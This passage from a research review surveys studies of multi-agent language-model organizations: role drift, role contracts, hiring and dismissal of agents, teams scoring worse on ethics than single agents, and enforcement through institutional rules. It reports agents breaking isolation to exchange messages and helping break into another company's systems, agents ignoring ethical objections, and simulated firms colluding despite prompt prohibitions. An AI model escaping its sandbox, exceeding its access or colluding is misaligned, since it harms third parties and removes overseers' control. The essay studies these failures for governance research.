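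Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, measured how often agents departed from their roles in teams of ten or twelve, with jobs such as planner, retriever, verifier and executor. When the agents had role prompts alone, an automated judge found that only 64–73% of turns fitted the agent's role. The agents tended to drift towards one another's jobs, as when a verifier started planning. Teams that mixed models from different makers did worse than teams with a single model.

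Their remedy is to check each message before the other agents see it. Every role has a contract that lists required and forbidden behaviours. The checker also measures how closely a message resembles the work of that role and of the others. A model then rewrites messages that go beyond the role, and the checker tests the new version. These are the results for the team of twelve on a set of business tasks:

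| Method | Turns that fit the role | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 67.4% | 59.2% |
| Role prompts and a fixed order of communication | 78.2% | 66.8% |
| Contract checks and rewriting | 93.5% | 76.4% |

The gain in completed tasks is good evidence that the checks help. The figures for role-keeping are harder to interpret. A single agent working alone scored 65.8%, nearly as high as the team with role prompts, although it had no colleagues whose jobs it could take over. The judge's scores may therefore reflect something besides departures from roles.

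The best-known study of failures in these systems, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), examined more than 1,600 records of runs on seven frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), 79% of the failures came from specification and coordination problems, not from the limits of the models. That figure includes unclear roles and missing constraints, which are the designer's fault, so it doesn't measure how often agents left their roles.

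An earlier version of the study, which covered five frameworks and 150 tasks, did list ignoring a role specification as a kind of failure. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that refining the role definitions and the coordination wasn't enough to solve the problems. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models won't be enough either, because good design "requires organizational understanding".

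Roles can also fail because nobody uses them. In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026) simulated a year at a software company with 15 agents. With the same roles and lines of delegation, stronger models spread the work fairly broadly, while weaker ones overloaded some roles and left others almost idle. The paper defines each agent as a pair, *(φ, ρ)*, where *φ* contains personal attributes such as background and experience, and *ρ* the agent's title, responsibilities and privileges. This definition separates an agent's role from its background, but doesn't include the agent's own goals.

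Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of their town for 15 days, with the same roles and rules. Four copies each used a different model, and the fifth used a mix of them. The outcomes ranged from stable government to the collapse of the whole population. Each setup ran only once, so chance may explain part of the difference, and a role as loose as "scientist" is hard to violate. But the roles and rules clearly left much of the outcome undetermined.

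### Norms that nobody writes down

Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that current agentic AI, meaning language-model systems that plan and act over a sustained period, lacks things that earlier research on agents made explicit. They list ten concepts from that research and mark "norms, institutions, roles" as "not modeled" in agentic AI.

They think developers expect models to learn social rules implicitly from their training data. They object that a norm's importance becomes clear when people decide to violate it. For example, everyone accepts that a driver may speed to get a woman in labour to hospital. Roles have similar unwritten limits. A boss can ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting, but not to deliver it to the boss's home.

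Violations like the driver's are rare and varied, so the Dignums expect models to have trouble learning the values behind them, even from large amounts of data. The data also come mainly from Western societies, whose values other societies may not share. The Dignums suggest starting with a traditional agent that has explicit goals and using language models for particular parts of its work. The agent can then check whether the model produced the expected result.

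"Not modeled" is too sweeping for roles, because two earlier frameworks, MetaGPT and ChatDev, had already given language-model agents the jobs of a software company. The criticism fits norms better, since a duty that exists only in a prompt has no separate definition of a violation or a sanction. The claim about what models can't learn is a prediction, and the paper reports no experiment to test it. A model may well handle the case of the speeding driver correctly, because people have written about it so often.

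Explicit norms don't solve the problem of justified exceptions. The contracts of Maliha and colleagues are explicit, but their system treats a departure from a role as something to correct. If a verifier noticed that the plan would delete the customer's data and proposed a safer one, the system might rewrite that useful message because planning isn't the verifier's job.

### An organization as a configuration

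Two systems from 2026 move more of the organization out of the prompts. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, define an organization as

*O = (R, μ, κ, ρ)*

where *R* is a set of roles, *μ* gives the model that plays each role, *κ* is the way the members coordinate, and *ρ* assigns responsibilities. They take the types of role from the management researcher Meredith Belbin and the forms of coordination, such as direct supervision, from Henry Mintzberg. The responsibilities follow a common business scheme in which each role is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. At most one role can be accountable.

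The procedure that combines the agents' work, such as voting or debate, is separate from *O*. A user can therefore change the model that plays the critic without changing the critic's role or the voting procedure.

This organization separates roles from models, but unlike the Dignums' seven-part organization, it has no objectives of its own, because each task comes from outside. It also can't represent a vacant role, because *μ* assigns a model to every role, and it doesn't represent what a model might be disposed to do.

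Chen and colleagues tested whether it matters which role is accountable. They kept the roles, models and coordination the same, and labeled the chair (played by GLM-5.2), the critic (played by a DeepSeek model) or nobody as accountable. Average scores barely changed under voting and debate, as expected, because neither procedure uses the label.

In a procedure called LLM-Blender, however, the accountable agent writes the final answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the average score was 0.34 with the chair accountable and 0.42 with the critic accountable. Scores were higher with the critic in all three repeats. In another set of runs, the scores were 0.34 and 0.48, respectively.

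The accountability label affected the result only by changing which model wrote the answer, whereas accountability is supposed to make people take more care. The best place for the label also changed when Chen and colleagues used different models.

The evidence is weak because each score is based on ten questions. Variants that should have performed identically differed by about 0.17 within a single run, so the differences of up to 0.20 between whole organizations could be mostly noise. Teams also had no clear advantage over the best single model. On HotpotQA, the best team scored 0.54 and the best single model 0.53.

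The design's layers are less independent than Chen and colleagues suggest. They argue that any organization can run with any procedure because procedures have no access to specific roles or responsibilities. But the LLM-Blender procedure depends on which agent is labeled accountable. Their conclusion still holds, because the procedure uses the first agent if none has that label. Even so, anyone who changes the responsibilities has to know how the procedure uses them.

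### Hiring and dismissing language models

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Skills to Talent*, object that other systems specify roles through "descriptive prompts rather than executable contracts". A prompt can describe an agent as an expert accountant even if the agent can't do accounts. They define an AI organization as a self-governing system of varied agents that has structured coordination, improves through experience, and creates, assigns, evaluates and retires its agents through set procedures.

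The OneManCompany system has a human chief executive and a staff of AI agents. Each AI employee has two parts. A "talent" is a portable package of a role, prompts, skills, tools and working principles. A "container" is the software environment that runs the talent and connects it to the company. If the company lacks a skill, its human-resources agent searches a market of talents, and the chief executive chooses from a shortlist. The talents come with benchmark results, which are better evidence of ability than the answers that OperA's gatekeeper gets from applicants.

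Yu and colleagues say they separate organization from capability, but they draw the line in a different place from OperA. The role description, like the skills, belongs to the talent, so it leaves the company when the employee does. The task is the part of their system that most resembles a role in older systems. Each task has a description, a status and a place for an employee, which can be empty. Tasks that depend on it can't start until a supervisor has accepted its result.

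The company reviews its employees every three projects. After three failed reviews in a row, an employee goes on an improvement plan, and one more failure leads to dismissal. This can work even if the agents don't care about keeping their jobs, because the company replaces poor performers and doesn't need to deter them.

On PRDBench, a set of 50 software projects, OneManCompany had a success rate of 84.67%, compared with 69.19% for the best earlier result. It cost about $6.91 per project. But it used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the earlier results came from other models, including Claude 4.5, so part of the improvement may come from the model. Yu and colleagues also haven't measured how much the reviews and other means of self-improvement contribute. The result shows that a company built this way can do good work, but not how much separating organization from capability helps.

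### The case for letting agents choose their roles

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) argues that fixed roles impose human limits on agents that can change specialty freely. The experiment covered eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. Dochkina reports more than 25,000 runs, although the three series in the paper's table add up to about 20,810 tasks. The tasks were artificial and ranged from a security review to a dispute between executives over resources.

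A separate language model judged each solution on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, with 1 to 4 points for each. Dividing the total by 16 gives a quality score between 0.25 and 1. The four main procedures differ in how agents get their roles:

| Procedure | How agents get their roles | Quality with 8 agents (GPT-4.1-mini) | Quality with 16 agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
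| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles to the others, which work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | In a fixed order, each agent sees the finished work of those before it and chooses a role or sits out | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce the roles they intend to take, then decide | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | All agents choose at once, using a record of roles in earlier tasks | 0.503 | – |

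The two columns come from different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column. Sequential also beat Coordinator by about 12% with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

Dochkina uses a role stability index to measure how far agents keep the same specialty from task to task. When agents chose their own roles, the index was close to zero, and a team of eight used 5,006 different role names. Some of these names may describe the same work, since "security analyst" and "security reviewer" could count as two roles. In other experiments, where agents built up skill profiles and received work that matched them, the index was between 0.75 and 0.91. Unstable roles therefore seem to result from the procedure as much as from the models.

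Agents in Sequential can see finished work, while the Coordinator's agents work in parallel, and Dochkina attributes Sequential's advantage largely to this extra information. The result doesn't show that free roles are better than fixed ones, because the Coordinator also assigns new roles for each task. A fairer test of free choice would have a coordinator assign the roles and then let the agents work one after another, with the same access to earlier work as in Sequential.

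Dochkina compared free and fixed roles directly in a smaller test with eight agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, a gain of 3.5%. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, a loss of 9.6%. Dochkina concludes that only sufficiently capable models benefit from free roles. If so, later models may benefit more. But Dochkina also calls pre-assigned roles an "anti-pattern", and a gain of 3.5% for one model is weak support for that claim.

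The argument also uses "role" to mean a specialty, such as architect or analyst. In OperA and the Dignums' logic, a role is a position that the organization defines, and Sequential has such positions. The agent in the third position may read the two earlier contributions and must decide whether to add its own. This position stays the same whichever model fills it, and it lets the agent choose how to contribute, as Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues recommended. Dochkina's results are therefore at most evidence against fixing specialties in advance for capable models.

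Free choice is riskier when the agents have conflicting interests, which these experiments didn't test. An author's agent that could choose its role for each paper might decide to review its owner's submission. The agents may also all decline the same job. Dochkina reports that weaker models declined to take part too often and left parts of their tasks undone. When this happens under free choice, no agent has broken a rule.

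Dochkina suggests a constitution for AI organizations in which only humans can change the mission and values. The system may propose standards for measuring and auditing the work, but humans must approve them. The agents control only the details of coordination. Dochkina has not yet tested this arrangement.

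## Do well-behaved agents make a well-behaved organization?

If an organization's objectives are separate from its members' goals, knowing that every member has good values isn't enough to predict what the organization will do. Suppose a conference has one honest reviewer who checks each paper's statistics, another who checks its references, and a chair who accepts every paper that passes both checks. The conference could accept a paper whose experiment harmed its participants, although all three people would have objected if they had noticed.

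This argument shows that good members can produce a bad result, but not how often they do. With language models, researchers can measure this by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team of agents that all run on the same model.

### One agent against a team

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned Than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 12 tasks. It defines an AI organization as a system of language-model agents that have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. It represents the organization as a triple *(M, E, P)*, where *M* is the set of models, *E* the connections along which they can send messages, and *P* their role prompts. The objective comes from outside the triple, as the task.

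Ten of the tasks belong to a consultancy. Each is based on a case in which a US federal agency took action against an organization or person. In one task, a bank wants to earn more from its loans. This task is based on a lender that paid to settle claims of discrimination against minority borrowers. Managers, specialists and interns discuss the request by email, and a communications director writes the proposal.

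In the other two tasks, a project manager divides a programming job among coders, who approve one another's work. The coders build a news recommender in one task and, in the other, a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1, with 15 runs of each consulting task and 50 of each programming task. The single consultant received a list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them, so that mentioning roles alone couldn't explain a difference.

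Seven language models graded the proposals from 1 to 7. The business grade covered qualities such as how specific, original and profitable a proposal was. The ethics grade used eight criteria, such as freedom from discrimination, adapted from the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. In the programming tasks, which needed no judge, business scores came from article views and cost per patient, and ethics scores came from the share of misinformation and of missed sepsis cases.

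With all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1, these are the organizations' average scores minus those of the single agents:

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

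All six differences for Opus 4.1 are statistically significant (p < 0.001). With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two settings but was unchanged in the third.

Single consultants refused requests more often than organizations did, and a refusal gets the top ethics grade. Refusals explain only part of the ethics gap between the two, however. For Opus 4.1, the gap on the original seven-point scale was 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them.

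Crowdworkers also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, proposals from single agents averaged 0.72 and those from organizations averaged 0.38 (p = 0.0004). The language models had given the same proposals average ratings of 0.85 and 0.42, so the crowdworkers' ratings showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Only one person rated each proposal, so it is unclear how much raters would have agreed.

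### A ranking that ran backwards

The news recommender has to choose 50 articles that together get at least five million views, with less than 5% misinformation. Misinformation tends to get more views in the data, so the two aims conflict.

In one run, the single agent ranked articles with the formula

`score = engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)`

In the corresponding team run, one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimize misinformation. A different agent wrote the ranking code, which used

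`score = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence`

and put the highest scores first. Take two made-up articles, and suppose the program is 0.9 confident in its assessment of both:

| Article | Engagement | Misinformation | Single agent's score | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober report | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Popular hoax | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The single agent's program recommends the report first, and the team's recommends the hoax. In the actual runs, misinformation made up 20% of the single agent's list, which got 2.7 million views, and 88% of the team's list, which got 4.1 million.

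Shen and colleagues explain that neither team member could see the other's work, so neither could catch the inconsistency. The team's formula doesn't include engagement, so the team's extra views were a by-product of choosing hoaxes. The formula would make sense for listing suspicious articles for a moderator to check, and the only problem may have been a misunderstanding about the list's purpose. The documentation had also loosened the limit on misinformation from 5% to 20%. In this run, at least, the team seems to have made a mistake rather than put profit above ethics.

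### What the researchers think went wrong

Shen and colleagues read the agents' transcripts and propose two main explanations. When a manager divides a task, each agent thinks about its own part, and requirements the manager leaves out of the instructions tend to disappear. Consultants with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't.

The other explanation is that objections had little effect. Some consultants ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. In the software team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

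The bank's request shows how an agent's objection can change within an organization. A single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer loans. Its response scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. An organization proposed looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000. Its agents had raised ethical concerns, and the proposal addressed them by adding a plan to document business reasons in case regulators asked. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

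These ethics scores don't measure the agents' values or any actual harm. A program that misses sepsis patients gets the same score whether its authors chose to save money or wrote it badly, and a program that treats every patient gets a perfect score even if many of the treatments are unnecessary. The two consulting grades also overlap. The business graders had to check that a proposal hadn't switched to an easier or more ethical problem, so a refusal raises the ethics grade and lowers the business grade. Shen and colleagues also define misalignment as departing from what the single agent does, so the single agent can't count as misaligned.

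### Does the gap appear in other models?

The same study found large gaps with Claude Sonnet 4 but not with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in organizations. Teams of GPT-5-Mini often failed to send emails in the right format, and single agents did better at the business tasks.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tasks with five Claude models. Four of the researchers had worked on the original study, so this isn't an independent replication. The software team had one project manager and eight coders, and most combinations of model and team design had about 30 runs.

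The sepsis program could not meet its two targets together, which were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Even treating only 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. Each program therefore had to exceed the cost limit or miss more than 5% of cases.

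The table shows how many percentage points worse teams did than single agents. The sepsis score is the share of cases caught, and the news score is the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So a developer can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that is safe on one task will be safe on another.

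### Objective, division of work or influence?

The single agents had the same objective as the organizations, so the objective alone can't explain the gap, but it can widen it. When Shen and colleagues added prompts that told agents to ignore ethics, single agents still refused to discharge sepsis patients who were in danger, while organizations were more willing to discharge them. On the news task, single agents also complied, and they scored about the same as organizations. A harmful objective therefore seems to widen the gap only where a single agent would resist it.

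The best evidence about dividing the work comes from the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, teams scored 24 points lower than single agents. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they account for 84% of the gap. On the news task, they account for 16% of a 12-point gap, and that 16% could be due to chance.

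Testing and noticing reduce the sepsis gap from 24 to 17 points, and adding attempts to fix the problem accounts for the rest of the reduction. Missing information seems to be only part of the problem, since some agents saw the harm and didn't try to fix it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which people are less likely to act when others could. The split isn't exact, because an agent can't fix a problem that nobody has noticed. The researchers also observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the behaviours may not have caused the difference.

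They did assign changes to the team, which makes the following results better evidence of cause. The figures are average gains in percentage points over the original team:

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Add a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Write a safety document for everyone | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Put one coder in charge of safety | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
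| Use a single agent instead | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The gains from the chat on the sepsis task and from the safety lead on the news task could be due to chance. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety. The safety lead could change any coder's files. In the Dignums' terms, the original team wanted a safe program but had no role clearly in charge of making it safe.

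Agents can also influence one another without dividing any work. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this in groups of 50 agents that had no organizational objective. At each step, one agent saw which of two opinions each of the others held, and then chose its own. The experiment covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. In almost every case, the probability of choosing the first opinion fitted the formula

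*P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}*

where *m* runs from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to +1, when everyone holds the first. The number *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* is the model's own leaning towards the first opinion.

For example, let *β* be 2 and *h* be 0.1. An agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, *m* is −0.8 and the probability drops to about 6%. The group can then stay with the second opinion for a long time, although every member leans slightly towards the first. If *h* were 0.5, the group would return to the first.

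With Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs allowed this kind of trap. But its agents always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when a large majority opposed it at the start. A group is "misaligned" here if it holds the opinion its members lean against, whether or not that opinion is the worse one.

Discussion can shift moral judgments too. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models in a group all found it more acceptable to harm one person directly for the benefit of others than they did when answering alone. Whether that is worse behaviour depends on one's moral theory. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports that groups of aligned agents settled into a consensus that suppressed dissent.

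A group can even acquire an aim that nobody gave it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation on OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. They found an unauthorized way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information about the tests. The incident wasn't an experiment, so it doesn't show what each agent would have done alone.

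Influence is therefore a plausible cause of the gap in AI organizations, where some reviewers approved work that conflicted with their own. But the comparisons of teams with single agents can't show how much the division of work and the contact between agents each contribute, because both change at once.

### Rules outside the agents

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) conclude that training each model to behave well won't be enough. Models may develop goals their developers didn't intend and may set safety principles aside under pressure. Even agents that are safe alone may act harmfully together. They propose governing groups of agents through explicit institutions, drawing on organizational models such as Agent-Group-Role and OperA and on electronic institutions such as ISLANDER.

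The institution has a public rulebook, called a manifest, and a "governance graph" of the standings an agent can have. In one version, an agent moves from *active* to *warning*, *fined* and *suspended* as it breaks rules, and can work its way back. A program called the Oracle checks public records of agents' actions for violations. Another, the Controller, applies the penalties in the manifest, and a permanent log records each decision.

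Each rule states who must do what, under which conditions, and what happens if they don't (the "or else"). Pierucci and colleagues argue that a prompt usually lacks the "or else", so an agent follows the prompt only if it is already disposed to. A self-interested agent will comply, whatever its private goals are, if the penalty is greater than anything it could gain by breaking the rule.

They also claim that institutions are easier to check than agents. A group of 100 agents contains 4,950 pairs that might behave badly together, and each new agent adds more. The governance graph stays the same size, so they argue that an engineer has to verify it only once and then monitor each agent's standing.

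### A test in a simulated market

In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on two simulated firms that language models ran for profit. In each round, the firms decided how much to produce of two goods, and prices fell as total output rose. Such firms can learn, without agreement or direct communication, to divide the market so that each dominates one good and faces little competition.

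The experiment compared firms with no rules, firms whose prompts prohibited collusion, and firms under a governance graph. There were 90 runs of each kind, using three models alone and in pairs. Collusion was graded from 0 to 4 by how far the market departed from the competitive result:

| | No rules | Prohibition in the prompt | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
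| Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The governance graph reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. Treating each combination as a single observation gives p = 0.031, the lowest value this test can produce with six observations. The written prohibition had no reliable effect, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the prohibition than without it.

This is good evidence that enforcement can work where a prompt fails, but the Oracle checked for specialization and market concentration, which the collusion grade also measures. Firms may have learned to keep those figures down without competing more in other ways. Their total profits did fall by 16%, though part of that was the fines. The governed firms also received a notice every round about their standing and how to recover it, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that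 of the notices.

Nor did the firms simply comply. The Controller imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty.

### Objections to governing by institution

The proof in Pierucci and colleagues' paper compares the penalty with what one agent gains by breaking the rules while everyone else obeys, but colluding firms break them together and may gain much more. It also assumes that the institution catches every violation. The companion paper corrects both problems by applying the condition from the careless reviewer's case to the whole profit from collusion, so the penalty has to account for undetected violations.

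The correction weakens the claim that an engineer needs to verify the graph only once. New agents may find more profitable ways to collude or better ways to hide it, and a penalty large enough for ten agents may be too small for a hundred. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that their approach moves the difficulty from designing agents to designing institutions. Someone still has to choose the standings, the signals and the penalties, and a graph that suits a market may be too slow for moderating harmful posts.

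Törnberg supports the institutional approach but warns that lessons from human institutions may not carry over to agents. An owner can copy or replace an agent, which makes suspension or a bad reputation much less of a threat. Törnberg therefore wants an identifiable person or organization to answer for each agent. Agents may also learn to satisfy performance measures without doing the work, and agents that enforce the rules may favour particular owners. He proposes testing institutions by putting matched groups of agents under different rules.

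Penalties are also a poor fit for the failures in the software teams. A fine can cancel the profit that two firms make by dividing a market, but no coder gained anything when the sepsis program missed a patient. The change that helped those teams most was writing down what a safe program had to do and giving one agent the responsibility and authority to make sure it did.
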